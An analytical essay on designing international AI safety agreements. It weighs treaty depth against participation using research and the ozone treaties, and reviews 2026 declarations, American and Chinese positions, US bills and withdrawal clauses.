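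In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high compliance may only show that a treaty required little. Governments choose which treaties to join and help to write them, so they tend to accept requirements they would have met anyway. Suppose ten states agree to require frontier developers to publish a safety policy, and nine of them already do so. Compliance is 90% on the first day, before the treaty has changed anything. A treaty that required developers to hold back dangerous models might reach only 60% compliance and still prevent far more harm. Downs and colleagues also argued that a state can gain more by cheating on a demanding treaty, so such a treaty needs stronger penalties.

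Defenders of the earlier view can reply that some states break rules they mean to keep. Most of the countries without a chemical weapons law had drafted one but lacked legal staff, which the threat of punishment would not have provided. Depth is also hard to measure, because it depends on what a state would have done without the treaty. Even if both points are right, a high compliance rate is not good evidence that a treaty works. To show that an AI agreement works, its supporters would need evidence that developers in member states behave differently than they did before, or differently from developers elsewhere.

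Later research suggests that the trade-off depends on an agreement's design. Michael Gilligan (2004) used a formal model in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* to show that it arises when every member must adopt the same level of policy. If members can accept different levels, negotiators can admit a reluctant state without weakening everyone else's duties.

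Thomas Bernauer and colleagues (2013) examined more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* Specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not, and offers of assistance increased it. This favours standards that set shared outcomes with strong checks over standards that prescribe detailed methods with weak checks. However, environmental monitoring rarely gives foreigners access to a country's most valuable companies, so governments may object more to monitoring of AI.

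### The ozone treaties

Negotiators can also start with a treaty that requires little and add stricter duties later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to cooperate in protecting the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. In 1987 a second treaty, the Montreal Protocol, added specific limits. Richer countries had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halve it within about a decade. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten more years to comply.

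The Montreal Protocol limited each country's use of ozone-depleting chemicals but let the country choose how to meet the limit. It weighted each chemical by how much it damages ozone compared with CFC-11. CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8, so a country with an allowance of 500 weighted tonnes could use 500 tonnes of CFC-11, 625 tonnes of CFC-113 or a mixture. The country could stay within its allowance through bans, taxes or permits that companies could trade. The United States used both a tax and tradable permits.

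In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol replaced its planned halving of CFC production and use with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They could tighten limits on chemicals already listed without a new round of ratifications, and could do so by vote if they failed to reach consensus. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the change. Every UN member state eventually joined.

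Critics question how much of the early progress the treaty caused. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, argued that the cuts of the late 1980s were consistent with countries acting voluntarily in their own interest. If so, the first version of the protocol was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. Voluntary self-interest explains the later phase-out less easily, because the phase-out went much further and included countries that needed payment to take part.

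AI negotiators could copy the procedure more easily than the limits. Governments can measure CFC-11 in tonnes, but they have no agreed unit for how much a model helps someone make a weapon. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes for CFCs, whereas an AI developer that holds back a dangerous model may have nothing comparable to sell.

### What governments agreed in 2026

Governments endorsed several texts on AI in 2026, but none was a treaty.

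| Text | Who agreed | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 innovation ministers' statement, September | G20 members | A preference for existing sector rules | Whether frontier models need new ones |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, and the European Commission | That testing before release should be mandatory | The tests, the pass mark and the enforcer |
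| Paris Declaration, November | Nine governments and nine companies | That signatories will publish test findings in a standardised format | The format, the tests and the deadline |

The United States and China both support the G20 statement, which is the least demanding option. MeriTalk reports that ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, adopted the "Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies". Under the principles, governments should apply existing sector rules "where appropriate" and add new regulation only where those rules fall short. Almost any national policy would fit, including having no frontier AI law. Ministers also backed open and transparent development of technical standards.

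*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, urges companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It says UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The signatories endorse several features of a demanding treaty, but commit only to exploring the institution. Most of them host no frontier developer, so they would bear little of the cost. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September.

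Britain, France and Japan signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Its signatories plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by "common technical standards, evaluation tools and methodologies". But they commit to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities".

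These two passages can be reconciled, because the common standards cover how to evaluate a model and the national ones cover how safe it must be. Suppose the signatories agreed on one test of how much a model helps novices make a biological weapon. Britain might block any model that at least doubles their chance of success, and Norway any model that at least triples it. A model that multiplied the chance by 2.4 would be illegal in Britain and legal in Norway, and both governments would be complying with the agreement. Britain could still see that Norway had accepted a higher risk, which would be much harder to tell if they used different tests.

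The word "recognized" gives authorities even more discretion. They could recognise another country's standard, an international standard or one written by industry, and the declaration does not require them to show that the standard protects people equally well.

The wording is firmer on shutdown than on incidents. Developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. That promise is weak because, as the European and American reporting laws show, whether authorities learn of an incident at all depends on how the law defines it.

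Participation fell from 20 countries to nine as the text became more detailed, which fits the trade-off. This is weak evidence because leaders could endorse the Call at any time but signed the declaration on a single day. Five governments signed both. Of the Network's ten founding members, only South Korea and the United States signed neither.

Britain hopes to involve more countries when it chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Each government could interpret these themes for itself. In September, Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband had been more ambitious, saying Britain would use its G20 year to seek a single set of global standards.

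The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could keep detailed duties out of the compact. Britain may also weaken its case if it asks other governments to accept duties that it has not yet written into its own law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

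### The American and Chinese positions

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The company leaders who spoke wanted more international rules. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for verifying what models can do.

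The Council's five permanent members, each of which can veto a binding decision, disagreed much more. The table draws on *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) and *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

| Country | Position on 23 September |
|---|---|
| France | States should write rules together under the UN and set up a global governance mechanism |
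| United Kingdom | A single set of global standards |
| China | More cooperation, giving equal weight to development and security |
| Russia | Each state should decide its own controls, and governments should hold talks by consensus |
| United States | No pause and no new global governance structure |

The United States had already taken this position in February. At a summit in New Delhi, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios spoke of rejecting global governance "for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). His reason was that AI cannot bring a brighter future if it is "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). At the Security Council, he added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift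 toward global governance". President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would watch the technology closely but "encourage it, not rein it in" (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

In these statements, the administration objects mainly to international institutions, and it is willing to promote its own technical standards. *U.S. wants to push its view of AI cybersecurity standards* (Starks, 2026) reports that an official in the Office of the National Cyber Director said it would use diplomacy to promote American AI cybersecurity standards. Washington might therefore accept a common test more readily than an international body that decides whether an American model has passed it. If so, the design that leaves states the most freedom over methods may not be the easiest for a government that values its sovereignty to accept.

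The American argument has some merit, because an international body could be slow to update its tests, and American developers would bear much of the cost of complying. But rejecting global governance does not protect Americans from a dangerous model that another country develops carelessly.

China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every state has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Fu warned that exclusive "small circles" of countries would split technical standards and make systems incompatible, and called on states to align their governance rules and technical standards. He also invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that China promoted. In November, Fu criticised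 governments for "overstretching the concept of national security" and erecting technological barriers (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). He was probably referring at least partly to American limits on chip exports.

China's position is compatible with a good deal of national discretion, because China could align its standards with other countries' while keeping different domestic rules. The position also fits well with equivalence. Fu opposed using a technological advantage to interfere in other states' internal affairs, and Chinese officials could raise the same objection to foreign inspections. A universal framework under the UN would give China a say in the rules without necessarily letting outsiders check its developers.

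China and the United States have found it easier to agree with each other than to join a wider group. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. The channel can still be useful without a definition, but each government can decide for itself when to use it.

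At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump again opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is only a goal, and an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice would meet it. One outlet, BigGo Finance, reported a broader agreement on AI safety (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but this is weak evidence of a new commitment.

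### A standard without the two largest producers

Neither the United States nor China signed the Call or the Paris Declaration. The two countries produced 88.7% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to the count that Bengio and colleagues reproduce.

Their absence matters more if they account for more of the risk. Suppose ten states host frontier developers, and negotiators can choose between two agreements. All ten states would join a shallow agreement that cuts each member's yearly chance of a disastrous lapse by 20%. A deep agreement would cut it by 80%, but two states would stay out. In the first column of the table, every state starts with a 5% chance. In the second, the two reluctant states start with a 20% chance each and the other eight with 0.5% each.

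| | Risk spread evenly | Risk concentrated in the two reluctant states |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 40.1% | 38.5% |
| Shallow agreement with all ten | 33.5% | 31.7% |
| Deep agreement with eight | 16.7% | 36.5% |

The figures are invented and give the chance of at least one lapse in a year. If the risk is spread evenly across governments, the deep agreement is clearly better even if two of them stay out. If those two account for nearly all the risk, the deep agreement achieves very little, and the shallow one is better. Frontier AI is closer to the second case.

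A standard could still bind American developers in the countries where they sell, as the EU's AI Act does in Europe. Control over market access gives governments much less influence over models that a company uses only internally or whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed the Paris Declaration themselves, but Google, Meta and Amazon did not, nor did any Chinese company.

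The companies' promise to follow standards from "competent national authorities" also means less if their home country has no such authority, which makes the proposals in the US Congress important. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main ones: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

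All three would leave stronger state laws in place. An American president could use such a law as the basis for signing an international agreement that sets a minimum level of safety, but not one that promises companies the same rules everywhere, because states such as California could still demand more. A treaty can override state law, but it needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

Some of the people running the UN's talks also favour a minimum. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, call for independent tests against agreed thresholds and a common reference baseline for safety. Each country would then decide what to add to that baseline. They also want a few countries to try cross-border "sandboxes", in which companies test products under official supervision, to see whether different regulatory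 systems can work together. This would produce some practical evidence about equivalence, although the countries that volunteered would probably be ones that already trusted each other.

### Exit and revision clauses

Governments may accept a detailed duty more readily if they can withdraw from it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless all the parties agree, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies that right.

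In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed earlier arms control and environmental agreements, including the NPT and the ozone treaties. They mainly covered what happens when one state wants to leave, and none set out conditions that would end the whole agreement. Finke recommends a fixed period for an AI agreement that caps the computing power used in training, after which a new organisation would specify when developers could safely do more. States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

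Finke suggests four months' notice of withdrawal because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. If an outsider began to catch up, a member could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short. About 28% of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites had notice periods of four months or less. The remaining members would have little time to respond, and repeating the eight-week laboratory trial on biology novices would take about half of it.

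A fixed end date could lead developers to spend the last year stockpiling chips and lobbying against renewal. An expert council could instead decide when the risk had fallen enough, but governments might disagree with its judgement and see it as a threat to their sovereignty. The terms of withdrawal can also cause disputes, as they did when North Korea left the NPT.

Easy exit also weakens the agreement, since a state can leave as soon as a duty becomes burdensome. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001) found that a clause letting governments temporarily escape their trade obligations can make agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided that using it carries a penalty. In AI, a state that suspended a testing duty might lose access to other members' chips or markets until it resumed testing.

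Finke's proposal concerns limits on development, but expiry dates may suit test methods better, because methods become outdated quickly. An agreement could make the duty to catch dangerous models permanent and let each test protocol expire after two years. Negotiators would have to decide what happens if members cannot agree on a replacement. If the old protocol lapses, a government that dislikes common tests can get rid of them by blocking a new one. If it stays in force, that government has a reason to negotiate, but everyone may be stuck with an outdated test.

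The Montreal Protocol reduced the risk of deadlock by allowing decisions by a two-thirds vote. Under the original rules, the majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so small countries could not outvote all the main users. Negotiators of an AI agreement could similarly weight votes by computing power, though that might give the United States something close to a veto.
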